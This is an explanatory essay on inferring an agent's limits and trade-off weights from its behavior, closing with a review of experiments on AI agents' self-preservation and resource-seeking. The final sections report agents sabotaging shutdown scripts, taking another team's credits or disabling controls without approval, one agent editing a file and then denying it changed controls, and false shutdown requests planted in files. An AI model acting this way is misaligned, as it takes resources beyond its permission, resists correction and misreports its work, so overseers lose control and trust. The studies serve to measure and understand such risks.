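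In linear problems like this one, the possible choices form a shape with flat sides, and the best choice is usually a corner, where several constraints bind at once. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a bounded shape and an objective whose weights come from a continuous probability distribution. With probability one, a single corner is the best choice. Each corner is best for a cone of objectives, wide enough that every weight can change a little without changing the decision. If the records are noisy, more observations of the same decision can locate the corner more precisely, but they can't narrow the cone.

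The paper acknowledges that these facts were already known in various forms. Its method estimates the decision and reports the whole cone of objectives, whereas many earlier methods pick one. The ambiguity has exceptions. Some corners fit only one objective if the observer assumes that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1. Curved objectives can also avoid the problem, which is why a catch of 5 tons was enough to show what fish was worth to the skipper. The result concerns someone who faces the same problem every time. If the hold or the quota changed, the next catch could rule out some of the remaining objectives.

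### Looking for paths not taken

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observer knows the reward, and looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains why the agent passed up behavior with a higher reward. In 2018, Glen Chou and colleagues reasoned that if a demonstrator could have gotten more reward by going through some region but didn't, something must have prevented it.

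Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume a noisily rational agent, which takes each permitted path with a probability proportional to e raised to the path's reward. Banning some paths makes the remaining ones more likely. If an agent without the ban would have broken it with probability p, and the agent didn't break it in any of N independent trials, the odds in favor of the ban grow by a factor of

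(1 / (1 − p))ᴺ

The first skipper's case shows how much this depends on p. If the reward is profit in hundreds of dollars, the catches of a skipper with no limit follow a bell curve centered on 5 tons, with a standard deviation of 0.71 tons.

| Possible limit | Chance of exceeding it on a given day without a limit | Factor by which one day within it raises the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tons | 0.001% | 1.00001 |
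| 6 tons | 7.9% | 1.09 |
| 5 tons | 50% | 2 |
| 4 tons | 92% | 13 |
| 3 tons | 99.8% | about 430 |

A single catch of less than 3 tons is strong evidence of a limit. For the limit of 8, the odds would reach 9 to 1 only after more than 500 years of daily fishing. These figures only compare a limit with no limit. They leave out the skipper who dislikes killing fish, because the method takes the reward as given.

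Scobee and Sastry's algorithm searches through possible bans on single states, actions or features of the environment. At each step, it discards any ban that a demonstration violates and adds the one that excludes paths with the highest total probability. It stops when another ban would barely improve the match between predicted and observed paths. Without this rule, it would end up banning everything the agent wasn't seen to do, because that explanation fits the demonstrations best.

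The researchers gave the algorithm 100 simulated trips across a nine-by-nine grid, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent making that trip would almost never want to move that way. The researchers also learned a reward function from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three squares that were clear.

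Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to settings with too many states to check one by one. In their example, the lower of two bridges is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it, so an expert takes the upper bridge. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower one. Their method trains a neural network to predict whether an action is allowed in a given state. It alternates between training an agent to get as much reward as it can under the current constraints and adjusting the constraints to rule out what that agent does and the expert doesn't. A penalty discourages unnecessary constraints.

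In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. Both the researchers' method and a rival adapted from a standard imitation technique learned to keep out. The researchers then transferred the learned constraints to a robot with two disabled legs and to a different robot with a different task. Only the agents using constraints from the researchers' method did as well as an expert. The rival's constraints kept the new robots out of the forbidden region, but these robots got less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, apparently because the rival's constraints ruled out too much.

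More recently, researchers have tried to get more information out of demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses several tasks that share a constraint but have different, known rewards. In the fishing example, this would be like watching skippers who sell at different prices but all stop at 3 tons. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for choosing where demonstrations start and end so that they reveal as much as possible about the constraints.

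Other researchers give up the assumption that the reward is fully known. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. At 3 tons, profit is still rising by $400 a ton, so the conditions require something to offset that gain exactly. If the observer knows the skipper's tastes, the offset can only come from a limit at exactly 3 tons. If those tastes include an unknown dislike of killing fish, the observer must look for combinations of tastes and limits that satisfy the conditions in every demonstration. Chou and colleagues do this for costs and constraints whose general form the observer already knows, and treat a state as certainly unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations rules it out. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint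 Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer shared constraints and individual preferences together from experts who pursue different objectives.

### How well the methods find known limits

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on five simulated robot tasks and two highway driving tasks. The researchers trained expert agents that knew a limit, such as a boundary on the robot's position or a top speed of 40 meters per second. Each method inferred the limit from the experts' behavior, and a new agent then learned the task under the inferred limit. The table shows how often the new agent broke the real limit.

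| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

Scobee and Sastry introduced the maximum entropy method, and Anwar and colleagues extended it. Liu and colleagues proposed the variational method, which keeps a range of possible limits instead of a single estimate. The adversarial method adds penalties to the reward. It had some of the lowest violation rates, but its agents often did the task badly. On the highway, they left the road much more often than the other methods' agents did. In the walker task, they earned 28 points before any violation, compared with 127 for the maximum entropy method.

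These conditions favored the methods. They were given the reward, and the researchers had chosen only limits that "matter", meaning that an agent unaware of the limit would break it to get more reward. Even so, in five of the seven tasks, the agents trained with the variational method broke the real limit in at least 7 percent of runs. The methods date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but any method would have much less evidence of a limit that agents had no reason to break.

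On small grids, the researchers could compare the inferred limits with the real ones square by square. Most of the methods produced agents there that behaved much like the expert, but the inferred limits were usually too large.

Lapses by the expert also make its limits harder to infer. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of demonstrations containing violations from 20 to 80 percent, the new agents broke the limits considerably more often. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm is particularly sensitive to lapses because a single violation removes a ban from consideration, so it would miss a limit that an agent kept 99 times out of 100.

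### The unused shortcut

When a limit forces an agent to give up reward, the agent's behavior can be very good evidence of the limit. Suppose the route over the lower bridge earns 10 points and the route over the upper bridge earns 9. A noisily rational agent free to use either would take the lower bridge 73 percent of the time. If it takes the upper bridge ten times in a row, the odds that something is keeping it off the lower one grow by a factor of about 500,000.

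But the agent may not know about the lower bridge. Suppose the observer starts out 80 percent confident that the agent knows about the bridge and is free to use it, and gives a 10 percent chance each to a limit and to ignorance. After ten crossings, the observer has almost ruled out the first possibility, but a limit and ignorance are each about 50 percent likely, and further crossings won't change this. An agent that is too heavy for the bridge would leave the same record. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include both what is prohibited and what is infeasible, and give the example of a car that stays below 100 kilometers an hour because of the speed limit and accelerates gently because of its engine. That definition suits someone who wants to predict the car, but it doesn't distinguish a driver who chooses not to go faster from one who can't.

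The record may also not show what the limit applies to. An agent that turns toward the upper bridge at a fork never approaches the lower one, so the ban could be on the bridge, the path leading to it or the field on the other side. The expert in the lion example may have no rule against the lower bridge and just not want to be eaten. If the lion left, the expert would probably start using that bridge, while an agent trained to treat it as forbidden would not.

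An observer can reduce some of these doubts by choosing the right situation. For example, the administrator could refuse the assistant's request for quota when the deadline is close and another team's unused allowance is within reach. The log might show that the assistant had read the page listing that allowance and had earlier used the same command to draw on its own. If the assistant then finished late without touching the other team's quota, a limit or a strong dislike would be a much better explanation than ignorance or inability. Tests that count how often AI agents refuse a profitable shortcut use the same reasoning.

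## How choices reveal the weights in a trade-off

An agent that gives something up to keep to a limit also shows something about how much the limit is worth to it. Suppose the assistant can protect a private customer record by masking it, but masking delays the job. If the assistant accepts a delay of 10 minutes and refuses one of 60, protecting the record is worth between 10 and 60 minutes to it. An observer who can set the delay can narrow this range by testing its midpoint. A trial at 35 minutes halves the range whichever way the assistant chooses, and five such trials reduce it from 50 minutes to less than 2.

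Ordinary logs seldom contain choices that require a trade-off. If masking a record takes no time, an assistant that would wait at most a second to protect it and one that would wait a year will both mask every record. A thousand such tasks make the tendency to protect records obvious, but they show only that the weight on protecting them isn't negative.

Even the range of 10 to 60 minutes depends on assuming that the assistant makes consistent choices, understands what masking does, doesn't choose partly at random, and has a fixed weight.

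### Testing choices for consistency

Economists have a test for the first of these assumptions. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938, hoping to free the theory of consumer behavior "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was no more expensive, the shopper reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that the shopper never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to longer chains of comparisons in 1950 (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Both economists assumed that an observer could see what the shopper would buy at any prices. Afriat needed only a finite list of purchases in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published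 in a journal in 1967).

Suppose the assistant has 12 credits a day to spend on masking records and on saving time.

| Day | Price of masking a record | Price of saving a minute | What it buys | Cost at the other day's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 credit | 2 credits | 2 records, 5 minutes | 9 credits |
| Tuesday | 2 credits | 1 credit | 5 records, 2 minutes | 9 credits |

On each day, the assistant could have bought the other day's bundle and had 3 credits left over. Its choice on Monday therefore suggests that it prefers Monday's bundle, and its choice on Tuesday suggests the opposite. No utility function that always counts more of both goods as better can explain both choices. The condition about "more" is necessary because a constant utility function explains any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

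A list of purchases passes the test if it contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other purchases. Afriat proved that this is all that utility maximization requires. If the purchases pass, then one can find a utility level U for each purchase, and a positive number λ for what an extra credit was worth at the time, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle *s* − cost of bundle *t*, both at *t*'s prices)

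A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist. Afriat later suggested measuring the severity of a failure by how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. In the example, they would have to shrink by 25 percent.

The test can detect inconsistency only if the budgets cross, meaning that each can buy a bundle that the other cannot. If prices stayed the same and the assistant had 24 credits on Tuesday, it could not fail, because it could not have afforded Tuesday's bundle on Monday. Even when budgets cross, the test can be easy to pass. In the example, the assistant fails only if it masks fewer than 4 records on Monday and saves fewer than 4 minutes on Tuesday. A buyer who spent all 12 credits each day but divided them at random would fail only one time in nine. Gary Becker compared shoppers with random buyers of this kind in 1962, according to *A Frequentist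 Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022). The comparison matters because a pass may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that almost anything would pass, as Beatty and Crawford observe in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* (2011).

The problem gets worse as the number of goods grows. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that, for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible choices that fail the test shrinks exponentially as goods are added. A contradiction requires a buyer's spending on one occasion to favor goods that were relatively cheap on another, and random spending across many goods rarely favors any group of them strongly. In simulations with prices as varied as those in a set of grocery records from Denver, random buyers facing ten budgets passed more than 90 percent of the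 time once there were nine goods. With 20 goods, they passed 95 percent of the time even with 50 budgets.

Choosing each new budget so that the buyer can just afford the previous bundle worked worse than using random prices, though it might seem to force more comparisons. With ten goods, 97 percent of random buyers passed, compared with 77 percent under random prices. Stronger assumptions about preferences made the test much harder for random buyers to pass. With 24 goods and ten budgets, practically all of them passed the ordinary test, but only about 0.5 percent passed when Crawford and Tian also required the goods to fall into six groups whose contributions to utility add up. An agent that weighs two dozen considerations could therefore look consistent whatever it did, unless the observer assumed something about how the considerations combine. *Revealed Rationality*, a 2026 paper that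 proposes Afriat's test for evaluating models without labeled answers, says it seems natural to test consistency within one role or persona at a time.

If the choices pass, the observer recovers a ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that any change to the utility numbers that preserves their order fits the choices equally well. Trade-off weights stay the same under such changes because they are ratios. Suppose the assistant had bought 8 records and 2 minutes on Monday, and 2 records and 8 minutes on Tuesday, which passes the test. If its utility is smooth, an extra minute must have been worth two masked records to it on Monday and half a record on Tuesday, since otherwise it would have moved some credits from one good to the other. Its weight changed fourfold without any inconsistency, because it had few minutes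 on Monday and plenty on Tuesday. So an estimate of a weight applies only near the mix of goods at which the observer measured it.

### What the agent believed

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Amartya Sen objected to reading preferences directly from choices. One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. A prisoner who stays silent out of a sense of obligation behaves just like one who prefers silence for its own sake.

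Another objection, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her. Suppose the assistant believes an unmasked record has a one in ten chance of leaking, and multiplies the harm of a leak by that probability. If it accepts a 10-minute delay to mask the record but refuses a 60-minute one, preventing a certain leak is worth between 100 and 600 minutes to it. An observer who assumed the assistant thought a leak was certain would underestimate that weight tenfold.

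Economists could reply that they never meant to describe the shopper's mind. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory takes choice as the basic concept and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of it, with no reference to motive. This is reasonable for forecasting grocery sales if shoppers' beliefs are expected to stay much the same. It is less helpful for predicting what the assistant will do. If someone convinces the assistant that unmasked records always leak, the longest delay it accepts will rise tenfold, even though its values haven't changed.

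Other economists put beliefs into the model. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a test by Echenique and Saito of whether people maximize expected utility using their own probabilities, which the observer doesn't know. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) connects Afriat's approach to a Bayesian version by Caplin and Dean. Estimating beliefs takes more than an ordinary log. For example, an observer could offer the assistant a choice between a bonus if the record leaks and the same bonus with a known probability. If the assistant is indifferent when that probability is 10 percent, it presumably thinks a leak has a 10 percent chance. This assumes the bonus is worth as much to it after a leak as otherwise. None of this answers Sen, because the silent prisoner may have no false beliefs.

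### Strength of preference and steadiness of choice

Real agents don't usually switch cleanly from always masking to never masking. The logistic choice model, which Marklund and Van Roy applied to comparisons of paths, describes a gradual change. With the amount of noise written out, it is

P(mask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/s))

Here *g* is how much better masking is than not masking, by the agent's own standard, and *s* is the amount of noise in its choices. When *g* equals *s*, the agent masks 73 percent of the time. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry studied an equivalent form, in which each option has a positive strength and wins a comparison in proportion to it:

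P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

The two forms agree if an option's strength is e raised to the power of its utility divided by *s*. When two options' utilities differ by one noise unit, *s*, the better option is about 2.72 times as strong as the other, so it is chosen about 73 percent of the time (2.72/3.72).

That percentage could come from a gap of 1 point with 1 point of noise, or from a gap of 10 points with 10 points of noise. Repeating the choice a million times would measure the ratio of gap to noise very precisely, but not the size of either, so an agent that cares a lot but chooses erratically looks the same as one that cares a little and chooses steadily.

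This problem mostly doesn't affect trade-off weights, again because they are ratios. Let *g* be a − b·t, where *a* is the value of protecting a record, *b* is how much each minute of delay counts against protecting it, and *t* is the delay in minutes. Suppose two assistants both have an a/b of 30, so each thinks protecting a record is worth a delay of up to 30 minutes, but *b* is 0.1 noise units for the first and 0.02 for the second.

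| Delay | First assistant masks | Second assistant masks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 73% | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 27% | 45% |
| 60 minutes | 5% | 35% |

An observer who tried only the 20-minute delay would probably conclude that the first assistant cares more about privacy than the second, while one who tried only the 60-minute delay would conclude the opposite. Trying several delays shows that both assistants are indifferent at 30 minutes, but not whether the second has noisier choices or just cares less about both privacy and time. To compare how much the two care about privacy, the observer has to make a further assumption, such as that their choices are equally noisy.

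Noise also makes tasks with no delay slightly informative. On these tasks, the first assistant would leave about 47 records in a thousand unmasked, from which the observer could infer that *a* is about three noise units. But *b* has no effect without a delay, so the observer still learns nothing about how many minutes a record is worth. The inference about *a* is also unreliable, because an assistant that overlooked one record in twenty would leave about as many unmasked.

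### Very large weights and values that move together

No finite test can prove that an assistant has an absolute rule rather than a very large weight. Suppose one assistant has a rule to mask every record, and another will accept a delay of up to 10,000 minutes, or about a week, to protect one. They will make the same choices unless masking a record takes longer than that.

Making a harm uncertain sometimes allows a test with smaller stakes. Suppose the assistant could save 60 minutes by skipping a safeguard, with a one in a thousand chance of exposing a record. If it weighs an exposed record as equal to 10,000 lost minutes, the risk is equivalent to losing 10 minutes, so it should skip the safeguard. If it weighs the record at 100,000 minutes, the risk is equivalent to losing 100 minutes, and it should keep the safeguard. This works only for agents that multiply harms by their probabilities,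 and people often don't when the probabilities are small. If the assistant instead has an absolute rule against exposure, the result depends on what the rule covers. An assistant that refused every risk of exposure could hardly open the file. One whose rule covered only exposure that was certain to happen would skip the safeguard and look as if it had a finite weight.

An agent's values are also hard to weigh separately when they vary together, as avoiding harm and frequent feedback did in the Deep Value Benchmark. If every exposed record also brings a customer complaint, and preventing both is worth 30 minutes to the assistant, an observer can't learn from more tasks of the same kind how much of the 30 minutes each accounts for. If exposure and complaints usually but don't always occur together, the observer can estimate separate weights, but not very precisely. With a correlation of 0.95,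 the estimates in an ordinary regression have about ten times the variance they would have if the two varied independently. Cases that separate the two are more useful, such as records whose exposure nobody would notice or complaints that have nothing to do with privacy.

### Choosing the next situation

Amin and Singh worked out how an experimenter should choose situations to find an agent's whole reward function. They set aside differences of scale and starting point, which never affect behavior, and tried to remove the remaining ambiguity by experiment. In one of their examples, an agent takes the shortest path to a square *x*, and the observer can't tell whether another square, *y*, is also rewarding. In a maze with different walls, the agent goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and stays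 wherever it arrives, *y* must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, of what *x* is worth.

Their first algorithm has two stages. It assumes that an experimenter can make any action lead to any state and can see what the agent would do in every state.

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. The winners go on to the next round until one state is left, which is the best. A similar contest finds the worst.
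2. In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The experimenter raises α if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays, halving the range each time.

If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale where the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 1 percent, about 20 experiments are enough. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that is indifferent to everything, because such an agent could imitate any other.

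Few experimenters have so much control. Amin and Singh's second algorithm works with whatever environments are available. At each step, it picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of reward functions even if the agent responded in the least informative way. If the best possible strategy can guarantee ruling out a certain volume in *n* experiments, this algorithm comes within ε of that volume in at most n·ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the total volume.

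They tested an approximate version on mazes of 100 squares, one worth 10 points, five worth 1 point and the rest worth nothing. The experimenter could move only the walls. With a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 points. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 points for the algorithm and 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The algorithm needed 16 mazes to do as well as that random method did with 25.

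Amin and Singh assume an agent that never makes a mistake. If the agent is noisy, one mistake can permanently send a halving search into the wrong half, and mistakes are most common near the point of indifference, where the search is heading. Bayesian updating is safer because a mistake only makes the true weight look less probable, and later choices can correct that. If the observer knows how noisy the agent is, the most informative delay is still the one at which the agent would mask half the time. For the first assistant in the table, one choice at 30 minutes gives as much information about the weight as five or six choices at 60. The observer doesn't know at the start that 30 minutes is the most informative delay, so they have to pick each delay based on the agent's choices so far.

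Adaptive questioning of this kind has a long history in preference elicitation, where a program asks people directly what they prefer. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed choosing each question by how much its answer is expected to improve the final decision, and stopping when further answers would hardly improve it. For example, if masking always takes 5 minutes, a company choosing a setting for its assistant doesn't need to know whether its customers think a protected record is worth 20 minutes or 40.

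### When there may be no fixed weight

Better questions help reveal an agent's weight only if the agent has one before anyone asks. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people chose between pairs of bets and also put a price on each bet. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion caused these reversals, but in 1979 they found the same pattern after trying to rule out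 such explanations.

In a later study, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to compare two road safety programs. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 deaths, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. The first program saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $614,000 a life. About two-thirds of the people who chose between the programs took the first, which implies that they valued a life at more than that. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally good. Hardly any of their answers implied so high a value, so the two methods give incompatible weights for most people.

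Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects which feature they attend to. Asking for a price draws attention to dollar amounts, while asking for a choice favors whichever feature seems more important. A consistency test may not detect this, because people's prices can be consistent with one another and still depend on an irrelevant number. In the experiment in which social security numbers affected what people would pay, the same people still offered more for the better of two wines.

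The evidence doesn't show that people construct all their preferences. Nobody needs to work out whether they would rather have $20 than $10, and Plott later argued that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. But the evidence does give an observer a reason to measure a weight in more than one way. The administrator could let the assistant choose between masking and finishing sooner at various delays, and separately ask it for the longest delay it would accept. If its choices imply a limit of about 30 minutes but it gives a limit of 5, measuring either one more precisely wouldn't settle what a protected record is worth to it.

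## What tests for self-preservation and resource-seeking in AI agents have found

Researchers have run many tests that give an AI agent a chance to take resources or avoid shutdown. The agent is usually a language model that can use tools such as a command line. If drives are easy to read from behavior, these tests should reveal them. A single act is often easy to score, since a program can check whether the agent moved money between accounts or disabled a shutdown script. But a drive is a stable tendency, and a single act can have several explanations.

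### Seven jobs with a shortcut

The benchmark *Instrumental Choices* puts agents in situations much like that of the assistant that asked for quota. In each of seven tasks, the agent works at a terminal with policy documents, logs and tools, and can do the job by an official route or take a shortcut. In one task, it has to keep a cloud service from running out of credits. It can scale down the service and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to submit a job under someone else's account, disable the controls that are about to end a training run, or tamper with the schedule for decommissioning the machine the agent works on.

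The researchers ran ten models three times on each of seven tasks under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the files and services to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, and together they accounted for 66.3 percent of the cases. No other model exceeded 6.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 percent of the cases.

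The table gives the number of shortcuts in each condition, out of 210 runs. Most of the counts can be calculated from the differences the researchers report between conditions.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
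| Baseline, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |

Two of these comparisons separate the effect of permission from the effect of usefulness. Permitting the shortcut raised the rate by 6.2 percentage points over the baseline, so some agents had been avoiding the shortcut because of the rule. Making the permitted shortcut useless then lowered the rate by 7.6 points, almost to zero. An agent that wanted credits or computing time for its own sake, or took resources out of habit, would have had reason to take them whether or not the shortcut was useful. The drop is good evidence that these agents took resources to finish the job. It is weaker evidence that they had no liking for resources at all, because they left the shortcut alone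 in 193 of 210 runs even when it was permitted and useful. It also can't show that agents with other goals would take the same resources, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points. Telling agents that success was critical had no effect. With the route blocked, most agents gave up the job instead of breaking the rule, and agents completed the task in only 12 percent of valid runs. In one pair of runs, both agents were 500 credits short after trying everything the policy allowed. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. Its limits are clearer in the log than any drive for resources, which is evidence against the hypothesis that drives are easier to see. Some of the other agents may not have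 found the shortcut or known how to use it.

The scoring was fairly reliable. Three AI models, including one of the ten tested, reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed in 83 that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In two of the other three, the scoring program had apparently misclassified a command that read a file as an attempt to change one. The program had also rejected two runs as invalid, but the researchers counted them by hand. In one of these, Kimi K2.6 edited the file that marked the official route as blocked, then reported that it had not modified any cost controls. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to the task in its own messages.

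### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment. Thirteen models solved a series of math problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

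Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. That reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when Palisade gave the shutdown instruction priority over every other instruction.

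A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In July 2025, the team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action was to request the next problem and so let the shutdown happen.

| What the model was told | Complied |
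|---|---|
| Solve the problems and submit the answers | 7% |
| The same, and allow any shutdown | 84% |
| The same, but shutdown comes before everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. When Gemini didn't comply after a warning to allow shutdown, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. In 89 percent of those cases, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the models were trying to finish the task under unclear instructions, but did not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

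One commenter on the post objected that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this behavior, avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task. On this view, the results with clearer instructions show only that the models give more weight to following instructions. Another commenter distinguished a narrow version of the tendency, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general one, in which training has given it a lasting inclination to preserve itself. The experiment fits the narrow version and gives no reason to assume the general one as well.

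The objection is right about the clarified instructions, since a model could have a drive to keep running and still give it less weight than an explicit order. The last row of the table is better evidence about motive. It resembles the test Ward and colleagues proposed, in which an outcome is guaranteed. After the answers were submitted, staying on could no longer help with the task, and the models allowed the shutdown every time. A model that wanted to stay on as an end in itself would have had as much reason to resist as before, unless it wanted this less than it wanted to follow instructions.

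Later work has mostly supported the DeepMind team. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs even when told to allow it, compared with 23.4 percent in Palisade's report. It never resisted when given instructions modeled on the DeepMind team's, though a hundred runs are too few to rule out a true rate of 2 or 3 percent. Thorstad adds that Palisade's result concerns a single task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4. But DeepMind also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own, so developers can't assume that an instruction that seems clear will be clear enough.

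### Who is asking

A model may also keep working because it doubts that the person asking it to stop has the authority. Attackers sometimes hide false commands in files that agents read, so some suspicion is sensible. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for checking whether a request came from a trusted operator. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on software repair tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 percent on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers at work.

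Without the checking tool, the rates on Terminal-Bench were much higher for some models, rising from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0 to 23 percent for Claude Fable 5. The researchers also planted false shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Fable 5 stopped for 1 of 32 requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Caution about strangers explains Fable 5's refusals better than a drive to keep running does, though an observer who saw only the refusals might have inferred such a drive.

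In the recordings of real developers, 60.8 percent of the failures to comply came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about authority doesn't explain all of them. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 got a message to stop because it had used 95 percent of its token budget, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench, about half of the agents that failed to comply gave no reason. The method can't detect an agent that tries to prevent anyone from requesting a shutdown.

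### When another model keeps score

In some tests, researchers ask a model what it would do and have another model judge the answer. InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, avoiding monitoring, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A high score means that many of the model's answers contained such behavior or reasoning, not that the model did any of these things.

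These scores depend heavily on wording. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. One version encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3 gave instrumental answers 81.7 percent of the time with the first instruction and 2.8 percent with the second. The difference shows how well the model follows instructions but provides very little evidence of what it would do without them.

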